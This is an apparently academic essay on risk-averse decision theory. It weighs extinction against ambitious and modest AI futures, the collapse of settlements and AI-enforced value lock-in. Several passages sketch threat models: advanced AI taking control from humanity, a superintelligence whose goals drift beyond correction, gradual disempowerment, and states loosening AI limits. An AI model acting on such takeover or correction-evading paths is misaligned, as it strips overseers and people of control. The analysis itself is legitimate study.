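A donation changes the chances only slightly. In the working paper, a donation to the Quiet End Foundation moves two chances in ten billion from each of the three other futures to extinction. A donation to the Happy Future Fund takes six chances in ten billion from extinction and adds three to the long happy future, two to the middling one and one to the long miserable one. The argument depends on that last addition, which reflects the risk that people who try to make the future long and happy may make it long but not happy. Pettigrew's examples include AI safety research, because people who imagine the worst uses of a technology in order to prevent them may give bad actors a blueprint.

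The Happy Future Fund ranks first by expected value and the Quiet End Foundation ranks last. A risk function of R(p) = p^1.5 reverses that order. The Quiet End Foundation then scores about 9.983 trillion, doing nothing scores 9.980 trillion, and the Happy Future Fund scores 9.979 trillion. At that exponent, Sheila the birdwatcher would accept a guaranteed 35 species instead of her gamble.

### Why a little caution reverses the order

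The two middling outcomes hardly affect this result, because their values are so small beside 10¹⁹. Choosing the Happy Future Fund over the Quiet End Foundation raises the probability of the best future by five in ten billion and that of the worst by three in ten billion. The values of the best and worst futures are equally far from zero, so a risk-neutral donor chooses the Happy Future Fund.

Under REU, Buchak's rule, the weight of a small change depends on where it falls. If R(p) = pⁿ, a small addition to a probability p counts for n × pⁿ⁻¹ times its size. For the best future, p is its prior chance. Avoiding the worst future is almost certain already, so there the multiplier is very nearly n. Supporting the happy future is therefore better only if

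5 × n × pⁿ⁻¹ > 3 × n, which means pⁿ⁻¹ > 0.6.

A risk-aversion exponent of n = 2 favours the Quiet End Foundation unless the prior chance of the best future exceeds 60%. Pettigrew sets that chance at one in a million, so any exponent above about 1.04 favours the foundation. That is barely more risk aversion than Sheila needs to choose the safe reserve.

So the result comes mostly from the tiny chance of the best future, which even mild risk aversion shrinks to almost nothing. It also depends on the generous assumption that the Quiet End Foundation can target the miserable future very precisely. The two chances in ten billion it removes from each future are a fifth of the miserable future's probability but only one five-thousandth of the happy future's.

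The published version drops this assumption, so the 0.6 condition no longer applies. Each charity instead changes the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and the other three probabilities rise or fall in proportion to their size. If s is the chance of the long miserable future, supporting the happy future is better roughly when pⁿ > s. With p at one in 100,000 and s at one in 10 million, the order reverses at an exponent of about 1.4. At that exponent, the birdwatcher would accept 38 species. The argument therefore needs more risk aversion than before, but still a moderate amount.

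The new numbers also make certain extinction better than doing nothing. In the working paper, doing nothing scores nearly 10 trillion at an exponent of 1.5, while certain extinction would score only a million. The donor there should make extinction slightly more likely, but certain extinction would be far worse than doing nothing. With the published numbers, doing nothing scores about −1.1 trillion, which is lower than the score for certain extinction.

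Pettigrew tests how far the published result depends on his guesses. With an exponent of 1.5 or more, it holds whatever the prior chance of extinction, including the one in six that the philosopher Toby Ord has estimated for the coming century. The result is less secure if both charities also spend money on improving whatever future survives. In his model, this spending roughly doubles the chance of the long happy future and divides the chance of the long miserable one by some number m. At an exponent of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund soon pulls ahead as m grows. At 1.7 it pulls ahead only when m is nearly 5, and at 2 it is still behind when m is 9.

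### When extinction beats the two AI options

The running example is much more hopeful than Pettigrew's model, since the ambitious option has a 60% chance of a near-best future. Suppose again that 5 of its 40 percentage points of extinction risk become a risk of a suffering-filled future, and let that future be worth −S. With R(p) = p², the ambitious option scores

−S + 0.95² × S + 0.6² × 100 = 36 − 0.0975 × S.

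This score falls below 0, the score of certain extinction, when S exceeds about 370. The expected-value score, 60 − 0.05 × S, falls below 0 when S exceeds 1,200.

The same calculation works for the modest option, with its suffering risk taken out of the 90% chance of a settlement. The table gives the value a suffering-filled future must fall below for guaranteed extinction to rank higher.

| Option | n = 1 (risk-neutral) | n = 2 | n = 2.585 |
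|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, 5% suffering risk | −1,200 | −370 | −215 |
| Modest, 1% suffering risk | −4,450 | −1,990 | −1,440 |
| Modest, 5% suffering risk | −850 | −370 | −265 |
| Modest, 10% suffering risk | −400 | −170 | −120 |

If both options carry a 5% suffering risk, someone with R(p) = p² ranks extinction above both once the value of a suffering-filled future falls to about −370, making it nearly four times as bad as a near-best future is good. If the modest option's risk is only 1%, she prefers that option to extinction until the value falls to about −2,000, well below the point where she starts to prefer extinction to the ambitious option.

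Pettigrew's assumption that pain and pleasure are symmetrical corresponds to −100. At that value, the suffering risk has to be much higher before extinction ranks above either option. With R(p) = p², it would have to reach 20% for extinction to rank above the ambitious option and about 15% for it to rank above the modest one. Someone who thinks the worst suffering outweighs any amount of happiness would rank extinction above both options at any suffering risk above zero, even without risk aversion.

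### Goods without an opposite

An obvious way to resist Pettigrew's argument is to give the happy future more value. Art, science and philosophy might be good in themselves, apart from the pleasure people take in them. A miserable world would lack these goods, but their absence is neutral, so that world need not contain anything bad to match them. The best future would then be better than the worst one is bad.

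Pettigrew accepts that this could work if the goods were valuable enough. By his estimate, they would have to make the long happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable to change the result at an exponent of 1.5, and about 8 times at 1.6. At an exponent of 2, on his numbers, the factor would be about 900, which seems too high because few people who love music think it matters hundreds of times more than all the happiness in the world.

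The reply works better in the running example, where the best future isn't a remote possibility. If such goods raised the value of the near-best future from 100 to 150, the ambitious option would rank above extinction as long as the suffering-filled future was worth more than about −550, instead of −370.

Another proposal is that the existence of intelligent beings or moral agents is good in itself. If so, the miserable future has some of this value too, which might be enough to make survival the better bet. Pettigrew doubts this because he thinks we value people's existence for what they can do, such as love and care for one another, and nobody gets to do these things in the miserable future. He adds that misery caused by human cruelty may be even worse than the pain alone.

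Most people want humanity to continue, and past generations made sacrifices on the understanding that it would, but they want, or wanted, a future that is good on the whole. A billion years of misery would frustrate that wish as surely as extinction would. Counting animals and digital minds doesn't help the case against extinction either, because it makes the bad future larger as well as the good one.

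Some philosophers think the asymmetry runs the other way, with the worst pain further from neutral than the greatest pleasure. In the working paper's model, a risk-neutral donor would prefer the Quiet End Foundation to doing nothing if the miserable future were even slightly worse than the happy one is good. With the published numbers, the miserable future would have to be about a hundred times as bad as the happy one is good.

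### Should other people's caution count?

So far the argument applies only to people who are averse to risk. Pettigrew also defends a stronger conclusion, that everyone should favour the Quiet End Foundation, even people who enjoy a gamble. This conclusion relies on his view that someone choosing for a group should give extra weight to cautious people.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that other people's attitudes to risk should count at all. Buchak treats such an attitude as a person's judgement about how to pursue their own goals under uncertainty. If the attitude is only that, it doesn't tell us what is good for that person. An elected representative or a legal proxy might have to follow it, but it's hard to see why anyone else should.

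Suppose instead that it does show what is in her interest. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that several plausible principles then conflict. Ann and Bob have the preferences in Allais's puzzle: they like a sure thing, but will gamble on a large prize when they are likely to get nothing anyway. A lottery with 100 tickets determines what they receive under each of two policies.

| Ticket drawn | First policy | Second policy |
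|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann small, Bob large | Ann large, Bob small |
| 2 | Ann small, Bob nothing | Ann nothing, Bob small |
| 3 to 100 | Ann small, Bob nothing | Ann small, Bob nothing |

Ann prefers the first policy because it guarantees her a small benefit. Bob prefers it too, because he would rather have a 1% chance of a large benefit than a 2% chance of a small one. But whichever ticket is drawn, the two policies produce the same benefits and differ at most in who gets them. An impartial policymaker should therefore be indifferent between them, and could hardly justify making a third person worse off to secure the first. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that, if REU is the right account of rational preference, the best response is to deny that preferences about risk reflect people's interests.

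They also find no good reason to give cautious people extra weight. Buchak concedes that her view is asymmetric, because it gives complaints about too much risk priority over complaints about too little. Pettigrew supports the extra weight with his case of the roped climbers, whose leader should turn back. A simpler explanation is that she shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. That also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if nobody knows how cautious the patient is, and why you may give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash. Pettigrew has to exempt such gifts by limiting his principle to choices that might cause harm.

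The consent explanation doesn't make either AI target acceptable, however. Nobody has asked most living people to consent to a 40% or 10% risk of extinction, and people who don't exist yet can't consent.

### The attitudes of people who may never exist

Counting future people's attitudes to risk makes Pettigrew's stronger conclusion harder to defend. He expects them to be cautious because most people today are, but caution may have evolved under scarcity, and a billion years of plenty might produce bolder people. Pettigrew replies that this would take a long time, and that the bolder people would live in the happy future. He adds that people in the miserable future would probably still be cautious, and that their attitudes deserve even more weight because they have the most to complain about.

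But the choice itself can affect what people turn out to be like. The philosopher Derek Parfit named a related difficulty the non-identity problem, which arises because many decisions affect which people will exist, and not only how well their lives go. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh apply it to risk by imagining a woman who can have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her settled thirties. The earlier child would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. The later child would certainly have a satisfactory life, and would grow up to love risk.

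Whichever choice she makes will be the wrong one. If she has the earlier child, only a cautious attitude counts, and it favours the safe life, so she should have waited. But if she waits, the only attitude that counts is a bold one, which favours the gamble, so she should have had the earlier child.

A standard remedy is to judge each choice by the attitudes of the people who would exist if she made it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh test this with another case. A child will have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life wherever the parents live. In a quiet suburb, the child would be slightly better off and grow up cautious. In the city centre, a different child would be born and grow up bold. A bold person rates an even gamble more highly than a cautious person does. By this remedy, the parents should therefore move to the city, even though the child there would have the same chances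 and a slightly worse life in either event.

Pettigrew anticipated some of this trouble. He thinks that, at least, you shouldn't take a risk if every population that might exist would, considered alone, lead you to refuse it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think this condition will rarely hold. The choice of a target for AI could easily fail to meet it. If a mediocre settlement raised cautious citizens and a near-best civilisation raised adventurous ones, each population might approve of the choice that created it.

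Mogensen's objection that nobody can work out how good a gamble is for people who exist in only some of its outcomes also applies here. Pettigrew avoids it by first adding up everyone's welfare within each outcome, but this method sometimes goes against what every affected person wants. Mogensen knows of no method that avoids both problems. In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), a reply to Mogensen, Pettigrew describes the objection as a tension between Buchak's reasons for her principle and the kind of utilitarianism that results from adopting it.

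These objections badly weaken the claim that everyone should choose as a cautious person would, but they don't affect the claim about someone who is cautious herself, or who thinks such high stakes call for caution whatever other people feel.

### Other ways to avoid misery

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that even a cautious person has better options than the Quiet End Foundation. She could work directly against things that might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. If two projects reduced the chance of a miserable future equally, but one made extinction more likely and the other made a happy or middling future more likely, she should prefer the second, however risk-averse she was.

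Pettigrew can reply that such threats may keep coming back over a billion years, while extinction removes them for good. But the extinction would have to be peaceful, and a voluntary one seems impossible. The founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement admits he would need everyone on Earth to comply, with no accidental pregnancies. Any realistic attempt would involve violence or catastrophe, which could easily leave survivors in a worse world. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh include reckless progress in AI among their examples, because advanced AI might take control from humanity without killing everyone.

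In the running example, reducing the suffering risk does much to keep the ambitious option ranked above certain extinction. With R(p) = p² and a 5% risk, the option ranks above extinction until the suffering-filled future is worth about −370. If designers cut the risk to 1%, and the other four percentage points went to extinction instead, that threshold would fall to about −1,800. Yudkowsky's proposal to keep descriptions of terrible outcomes out of an AI's goals is meant to reduce the suffering risk.

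### Does the argument refute the rule?

Many readers will think a rule must be wrong if it recommends hastening human extinction. REU is supposed to describe reasonable caution, and hardly any cautious person would end the world to avoid a one-in-ten-million chance of a miserable future when a happy one was a hundred times more likely.

Pettigrew takes this response seriously, but thinks longtermists are badly placed to make it. They already ask people to give up near-certain benefits, such as saving children from malaria, for a minute chance of an enormous one, and they pride themselves on following such arguments wherever they lead. They also can't easily object that ending humanity would violate people's rights, since some of them hold that stakes this large override most other moral considerations. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* leaves open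 whether the fault lies in the rule, in how longtermists add up value, or in the idea that morality is only about producing good outcomes.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh offer more specific evidence against the rule. They imagine that our planet and another share a fate, with a 70% chance that both become utopias and a 30% chance that both become dystopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. With R(p) = p², a single planet's gamble scores −2, so a cautious humanity would rather die out. It could do so now, or it could wait for technology that has a 50% chance of letting it reach the other planet and prevent a civilisation from arising there as well.

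Dying out now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, even though waiting offers a chance to prevent the gamble elsewhere. If the gamble is bad enough to justify dying out here, that chance should make waiting the better option. Waiting halves the chance of a dystopia on the other planet from 30% to 15%, which reduces its weight from 0.51 to about 0.28. But it also halves the chance of a utopia there from 70% to 35%, which reduces its weight more, from 0.49 to about 0.12. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a good enough reason to abandon REU. The case does show that disliking risk differs from being concerned about suffering, since someone who mainly wanted to prevent suffering would wait.

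Someone who replaces the risk-averse rule with expected value avoids Pettigrew's conclusion on his numbers, but not in general. If each option in the running example carries a 5% risk of a suffering-filled future, expected value also ranks extinction above the ambitious option when that future is worse than −1,200, and above the modest option when it is worse than −850. To rule out that ranking altogether, she would have to set a limit on how bad a future can be, or deny that any amount of suffering counts as a reason for ending humanity.

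## What if the mediocre settlement later collapses?

The comparisons so far give a mediocre settlement its full value once it is set up. But a settlement can survive its first dangers and still fail centuries later. Bostrom calls this subsequent ruination if humanity has reached technological maturity by then. The possibility matters most to a cautious person, because she gives up the chance of a near-best future for something that lasts. In the running example, even a 6% chance of later collapse makes the modest option the worse choice for someone with R(p) = p².

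### How a secure settlement can fail

States may keep competing under a settlement that looks secure because nobody is fighting, the AI systems follow orders and people live well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists new competitive pressures among the challenges that advanced AI would bring, alongside highly destructive technologies and AI takeover. If several states each command a bounded AI, a state that waits for human approval at every step may fall behind one that doesn't. Each state then has a reason to loosen its limits a little, and after a few generations the systems may no longer be bounded in any useful sense, even though no government decided to abandon the modest target.

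New technology is another danger. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been useful or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing and global cooperation. At present, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and a few people would use almost any weapon they could get.

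Suppose ten million people could each build a weapon capable of destroying civilisation, and each had a one in a billion chance of using it that way in a given century. The chance that somebody did so would be about 1% per century. Powerful AI could make these weapons easier to build even if it always obeyed its users. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the basic danger of superintelligence is that it confers power and lowers the barriers to dangerous technologies, whether or not a "rogue" system escapes control.

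People could also lose control of the settlement without any attack, a process researchers call gradual disempowerment. Governments now need people to pay taxes and serve in armies, and companies need workers and customers, which gives ordinary people some influence over both. If AI systems take over these roles one at a time, people lose that influence, even though each step may be legal, convenient and popular. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post, describes humanity voluntarily giving up control to its own AGIs without conflict. A modest target offers little protection against this, because a system that does only what people authorise will still take over any role they authorise it to fill.

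The essay series *The Intelligence Curse* recommends putting AI in the hands of ordinary people and making institutions more democratic, so that they keep serving human needs. Institutions can also fail because they don't notice their mistakes. If regulators rely on AI systems to check whether other AI systems are safe, an error the systems share may go uncorrected for decades. Making the settlement permanent could prevent some kinds of collapse, but it would also preserve errors like this one.

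### Small rates over many centuries

The hazard rate is a settlement's chance of ruin in a given century if it is still standing when that century begins. If the rate is a constant h, the chance of surviving T centuries is (1 − h) to the power T.

| Hazard per century | Ruin within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years | Within 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
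| 0.6% | 5.8% | 45% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

People living in the settlement would struggle to learn the collapse rate from experience. At 0.6% a century, the settlement would have a 94% chance of surviving its first thousand years, so surviving that long would be weak evidence that the true rate was lower.

The rate could also rise, for instance if people came to depend more on systems they didn't understand. If it started at 0.1% per century and doubled every century, the chance of ruin would be 0.7% over the first 300 years and 72% over the first 1,000.

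### How much collapse can the modest option bear?

Suppose that only the modest option faces later collapse, with a total chance c, and that a collapsed settlement is worth 0, the same as extinction. The chance of a lasting settlement is then 0.9 × (1 − c), and with R(p) = p² the modest option's REU is

50 × 0.9² × (1 − c)² = 40.5 × (1 − c)².

The modest option's score falls to 36, the same as the ambitious option's, when c, the total chance of collapse, is about 5.7%. Over ten centuries, that is about 0.6% per century. At an exponent of 2.585, roughly the most caution Buchak considers reasonable, the scores are equal when the total chance is 12.8%, or about 1.4% per century.

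A chance of collapse that both options share doesn't change their ranking, just as a shared danger from rivals doesn't, so the comparison depends on the difference between their chances of collapse. If a near-best civilisation had a 1% chance of collapse per century, the settlement could have a chance of nearly 1.6% per century and still be the better option over ten centuries.

The length of the period also matters. Over a million years, a difference between the two hazards of about six in a million per century would offset the whole 5.7%. Nobody could measure a difference that small, so someone who cares about the very long run can't base her choice on direct estimates of the hazards and needs a reason to think that one of them will fall nearly to zero.

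### Late collapses, survivors and suffering

A late collapse does less harm because the settlement has already delivered some of its value. If it had delivered half before collapsing, it would be worth 25, and the modest option would stay ahead with p² until the chance of collapse reached about 12%. If it had delivered four fifths, the modest option would stay ahead until that chance reached 33%. Once it had delivered eight ninths, the ambitious option wouldn't be ahead even if collapse were certain.

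Whether a collapse counts as late depends on how long the settlement could have lasted. For someone who cares mainly about the next thousand years, a collapse after 900 years destroys a tenth of the value she hoped for. For someone who cares about the whole of a settlement that could have lasted a billion years at a steady level, the same collapse leaves less than a millionth of the value, so the 5.7% limit applies.

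A collapse may also leave survivors. Rendall points out in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that most of the dangers people call existential probably wouldn't kill everyone. A nuclear war might kill most of humanity and end civilisation, but people could live on for a very long time afterwards.

Their descendants might then rebuild and have to face advanced AI again. If they choose the modest target again, with the same 10% risk of extinction, and the new settlement lasts, it counts for the full 50. The modest option then remains better than the ambitious one until the chance of the first collapse reaches 57%. But the second attempt could easily be more dangerous, since the collapse may have destroyed the computers and killed the few specialists who knew how to align AI. If the second attempt carries a 40% risk of extinction, the limit falls to 14%.

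Collapse could also be worse than extinction. A ruler might seize the settlement's obedient machines, or the winners of a war might torment the losers' digital minds. If collapse always led to a suffering-filled future worth −100, the modest option would lose its lead once the total chance of collapse reached about 1.7%, or less than 0.2% per century over ten centuries. That assumes the ambitious option carries no suffering risk. If it carries the 5% risk used earlier, the collapse threshold returns to about 5.6%.

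### The time of perils

Many people who worry about extinction think the danger will soon pass. According to the time of perils hypothesis, which goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, existential risk is high while humanity learns to handle its new technologies, and drops to a low level if humanity survives that period.

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad shows how much depends on this hypothesis. He starts with a model by Toby Ord in which every century has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v × (1 − r)/r. With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one, while with a risk of 0.1% it is worth 999. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth adds a tenth of one century's value, however large the initial risk.

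Survival is worth far more if the danger eventually passes. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries instead, the same reduction is again worth only about a tenth of a century, because humanity will almost certainly die out before the period ends. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day, who should spend a great deal on staying alive if the danger lasts a weekend but try to enjoy the time she has if it lasts a year.

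The hypothesis therefore helps only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting this and finds them all inconclusive.

- **Humanity will become wiser.** Greater unity, for example, would make governments care about everyone's safety and not only their own citizens'. But India and China each already contain over 15% of the world's people, so a government of the whole world would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either of theirs. Even for a country with 5%, the factor would be only twenty. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis needs a change many times larger.
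- **Humanity will become richer.** In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a society that allocates its resources well shifts workers into safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad replies that the dangers people fear most come from technology, not consumption, and that safety research can be dangerous too. Technology for deflecting asteroids could also direct one at Earth. Each country would also prefer to let others pay for the world's safety.
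- **Humanity will settle other planets.** This would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at only one in ten thousand over the next century, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. A superintelligence that had conquered Earth would hardly have trouble with a colony on Mars. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but they are millennia away.

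These objections also apply to a modest settlement that relies on wise leaders, wealth or a few colonies to stay safe. Thorstad explicitly leaves aside the argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period, so the objections don't apply in the same way to an ambitious AI.

### Could AI end it?

Carl Shulman, quoted in *Duration of the time of perils*, expects the rate of existential catastrophe to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He expects cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation to stop engineered diseases, advanced technology to protect neutral countries from a nuclear winter, local production to let industry regrow after a disaster, and aligned AI to block threats from misaligned AI. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that new inventions have often upset the existing order, and that this source of disruption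 would disappear once a civilisation had invented all the major technologies. If the number of possible inventions is finite, that civilisation would also have no dangerous ones (Bostrom's "black balls") left to discover, though it would still have to live with those it had already found.

In a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, David Bernard examines what has to be true for AI to bring this about. An aligned AI would have to be capable of dealing with every other existential risk, including great power wars, which may be harder to prevent than natural disasters. It would have to stop anyone from deploying a misaligned AI, and stay aligned itself indefinitely. Malicious people would have to be kept from ever gaining control of an AI that follows its operator's wishes, and there would have to be no fatal danger that nobody had thought of. If each of these five conditions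 had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only 59%. But they are probably not independent, since an AI capable enough to prevent every war would also be more likely to detect a misaligned rival.

Rendall's case for hope doesn't need high confidence in any of this. In *Extinction risk and longtermism* he considers the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change that assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving a century, which he finds plausible, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand years, which he thinks is far too low.

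He argues that it is a mistake to treat every danger as one that people face again each year. Nuclear war is a *state risk*, which lasts as long as the weapons exist. The arrival of superintelligence may be a *transition risk*, which people face only once. Some dangers may also turn out not to exist, in which case waiting longer doesn't make them more likely to occur.

Uncertainty about the rate of collapse also improves the odds of long survival. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% per century. The average is about 0.5%, and at that constant rate a settlement would have a 0.6% chance of lasting 100,000 years. But its chance is almost zero if the true rate is 1% and 90% if it is 0.01%, which averages to about 45%. Rendall gives a probability of 5% or 10% that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, perhaps a benevolent superintelligence with a permanent lead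 over every competitor. He admits this is only his judgement.

That is enough to show that the far future still matters, which is Rendall's purpose, but not to make a modest settlement safe. A settlement that had a 10% chance of lasting and otherwise collapsed early would score 0.4 with p². If the ambitious future would last, defenders of a modest settlement need reasons to expect it to have at least a 94% chance of survival.

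Forethought suggests expecting less because a world that needed saving from extinction is more likely than others to be badly coordinated or vulnerable in the long run. If people choose a modest target because governments don't trust one another with anything stronger, the same distrust will threaten the settlement later. It would also threaten an ambitious project in that world, at least until the project's AI was powerful enough to stop the governments from fighting.

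### Which target lowers the later hazard more?

If the hazards fall nearly to zero after ten centuries, the 5.7% limit applies, and the choice depends on what happens during those centuries. If the hazards stay constant forever, the choice depends on the ratio between them.

Suppose a near-best century is worth 2 and a mediocre one 1, and the hazard is a under the ambitious option and m under the modest one. When the hazards are small, Thorstad's formula makes a future worth roughly its value per century divided by its hazard. The ambitious option is therefore worth about 0.6 × 2/a and the modest one about 0.9 × 1/m, so a risk-neutral person should choose the modest option if m is less than three quarters of a. With the fixed values of 100 and 50, she would always have chosen the ambitious option, but here a mediocre settlement can be worth more in total if it lasts long enough.

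Someone with R(p) = p² weights each further century by the square of the chance of reaching it. This has almost the same effect as doubling both hazards, so it leaves their ratio unchanged. She also squares the initial chances of survival, 0.6 and 0.9, and therefore prefers the modest option until its hazard, m, is 12.5% higher than the ambitious option's, a. If the ambitious future had a hazard of 0.1% per century, she would prefer the settlement only if its hazard were no more than about 0.11%.

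The ambitious target's advantage is that a superintelligence acting on human values would be able and motivated to reduce the risk of a later collapse to almost nothing. It could watch for dangerous weapons everywhere, prevent wars and stop rival AIs. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) observes that delaying superintelligence could raise the danger from synthetic biology and other new technologies, because superintelligence could reduce most existential risks. A settlement that never built a superintelligence would face those risks for as long as it lasted, with weaker tools.

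But such an AI would be a single point of failure. If its goals drifted after five hundred years, or an unusual situation revealed a flaw, people might be unable to stop it. Of Bernard's conditions, staying aligned indefinitely is the hardest for the ambitious target to meet, because people couldn't correct the AI if it failed. The modest target has most trouble with the condition about malicious operators, since its systems take orders forever. Bernard also asks how much freedom people would have to give up for an aligned AI's protection. A future under constant surveillance might be safe but no longer near-best.

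A modest settlement can keep several independent institutions, each able to stop the others' mistakes. Suppose one potentially fatal mistake occurs every century, and three institutions check for it, each missing it one time in ten. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1% per century. If they all use the same AI model, they may miss the same mistakes, and the chance could be as high as 10%.

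But independence raises the risk when each state has the power to destroy. If ten states can each cause ruin, and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a century, the hazard is about 1%, above the 0.6% limit that applies when the rival option faces no collapse. If only one state had the weapons, the hazard would fall to 0.1%, but nobody outside that state could correct its mistakes. The modest target therefore needs many institutions that can stop a dangerous action and very few that can carry one out. This is hard to arrange in a vulnerable world, because many actors can build the means of destruction, and stopping them all may take universal monitoring that a settlement with limited AI can't provide.

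## Does locking in a modest settlement reduce uncertainty about value?

If a settlement might collapse, people have a reason to make it permanent. Once nobody can change its laws or its rulers' values, many of the ways it could fail disappear, and its distant future becomes almost as predictable as next year. But citizens who knew every law and institution of the next ten thousand years could still be unsure whether the arrangement was worth 70 or 30. Lock-in can even increase this uncertainty, because it repeats one arrangement over and over.

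### One draw or a hundred

Divide the future into T periods, and let the quality of each be a random number with an average of 50 and a variance of s². The total value of the future is the sum of these qualities.

If each of the T periods gets an independent draw with variance s², the variances add, so the total has variance T·s². Under lock-in, the first draw sets the quality of every later period, so the total is T times that draw. Multiplying a random quantity by T multiplies its variance by T², so the total has variance T²·s².

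Suppose there are 100 periods and the quality of each has a standard deviation of 20. The standard deviation of total quality is then 200 with fresh draws and 2,000 under lock-in, so the standard deviation of average quality is 2 with fresh draws and 20 under lock-in. Expected quality is 50 either way, but good and bad periods offset each other only with fresh draws.

This can change a cautious person's decision in the running example. Suppose the locked-in settlement is equally likely to be worth 30 or 70, which gives a standard deviation of 20. With R(p) = p², the modest option scores 0.9² × 30 + 0.45² × 40 = 32.4. That is well below the 40.5 it scores when the settlement is certain to be worth 50, and below the ambitious option's 36. With fresh draws, the settlement might be worth 48 or 52, and the modest option would score 39.7, still above the ambitious option.

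The comparison assumes that the ambitious option's prize has a certain value. If that value were proportionally as uncertain as the settlement's, both scores would fall by a fifth, and the modest option would lead again. Lock-in therefore hurts the modest option only if people know less about the value of the settlement than about the value of the future an ambitious AI would build.

### When values wander

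Fresh draws are a poor model of history because values persist. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should learn, cites research on how families, friends and the media pass values from one generation to the next. Some differences in values go back to events whose institutional causes vanished long ago. According to *Position*, values and institutions stabilize each other.

Values can also drift, meaning that they change gradually without anyone choosing the direction. Suppose quality starts at 50 and each period adds a random step, up or down, with variance s². A step in the first period affects all T periods, a step in the second affects T − 1 of them, and so on. The variance of the total is

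s² × (T² + (T − 1)² + … + 1²), or roughly s² × T³/3.

For a long future, this is far larger than the T²·s² of lock-in. With 100 periods and steps of 20, the average quality would have a standard deviation of 116, far beyond the scale. Even steps of 2 would give a standard deviation of nearly 12. Anyone who knew the settlement was worth 50 could remove all this uncertainty by locking it in at that value.

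If the starting quality is uncertain too, lock-in keeps that uncertainty but prevents drift from adding more. The table compares several patterns over 100 periods, each with a first-period standard deviation of 20.

| How quality changes | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|
| Fresh draw every period | 2 |
| Fresh draw every ten periods | 6 |
| Correlation of 0.9 between one period and the next, with a pull back towards 50 | 8 |
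| Correlation of 0.99, with the same pull | 17 |
| One draw, locked in | 20 |
| One draw, then random steps of 2 | 23 |
| One draw, then random steps of 5 | 35 |

Lock-in is therefore less risky if quality would otherwise drift without limit, but riskier if something tends to bring it back. A free press, elections and the chance to move abroad might do this by helping people notice and correct mistakes. The case for lock-in is stronger where these are weak.

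The expected quality may also change over time. If an open settlement improved by 0.2 points per period, its average over 100 periods would be about 60. Locking it in at the start would lower that average by about 10 points and widen the spread. If the open settlement declined at the same rate, locking it in would raise the average by about 10 points.

### How AI could make a settlement permanent

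Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman also define *global value lock-in*. It happens when the many different values that powerful actors might come to hold narrow to a much smaller set. All powerful actors then hold values from that set and are very unlikely ever to adopt any from outside it, though laws, borders and leaders may keep changing.

Their main mechanism is an AI that enforces a constitution and checks its working versions against stored copies of the original. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* extends this to treaties. Two rival countries could agree that all their military and police AIs will obey a treaty, provided each can inspect the other's systems well enough to verify this, so lock-in doesn't require a world government. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares such systems to scriptures and constitutions, which have helped religions and states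 last for centuries partly because people could copy the texts unchanged. An AI supporter could also be copied exactly, and it could stay loyal indefinitely.

People might also preserve their own values by staying alive. Forethought imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could upload his mind or train an AI to imitate him closely, and then fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People might also learn to edit their own minds. A believer could make his faith immune to evidence, and social pressure might lead others to make their hatred of some unpopular opinion permanent. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works in a similar way, a society whose members stopped dying, or designed their children to agree with them, could lose one of its main sources of moral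 progress without noticing.

The division of space could become permanent early on. If defending a star system is much easier than conquering one, whoever gets it first can keep it indefinitely. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and other galaxies. A first-come rule would favour whoever was strongest at the time, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Fairer rules could also go badly if they rested on a moral mistake. On a linear view, this division could matter more than everything the settlement does on Earth.

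A regime doesn't need all these technologies at the start. A government that can secure ten years in power may use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure another forty. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Rulers of any kind have a motive to try it, since neither a liberal nor a fascist government would want to risk being succeeded by the other.

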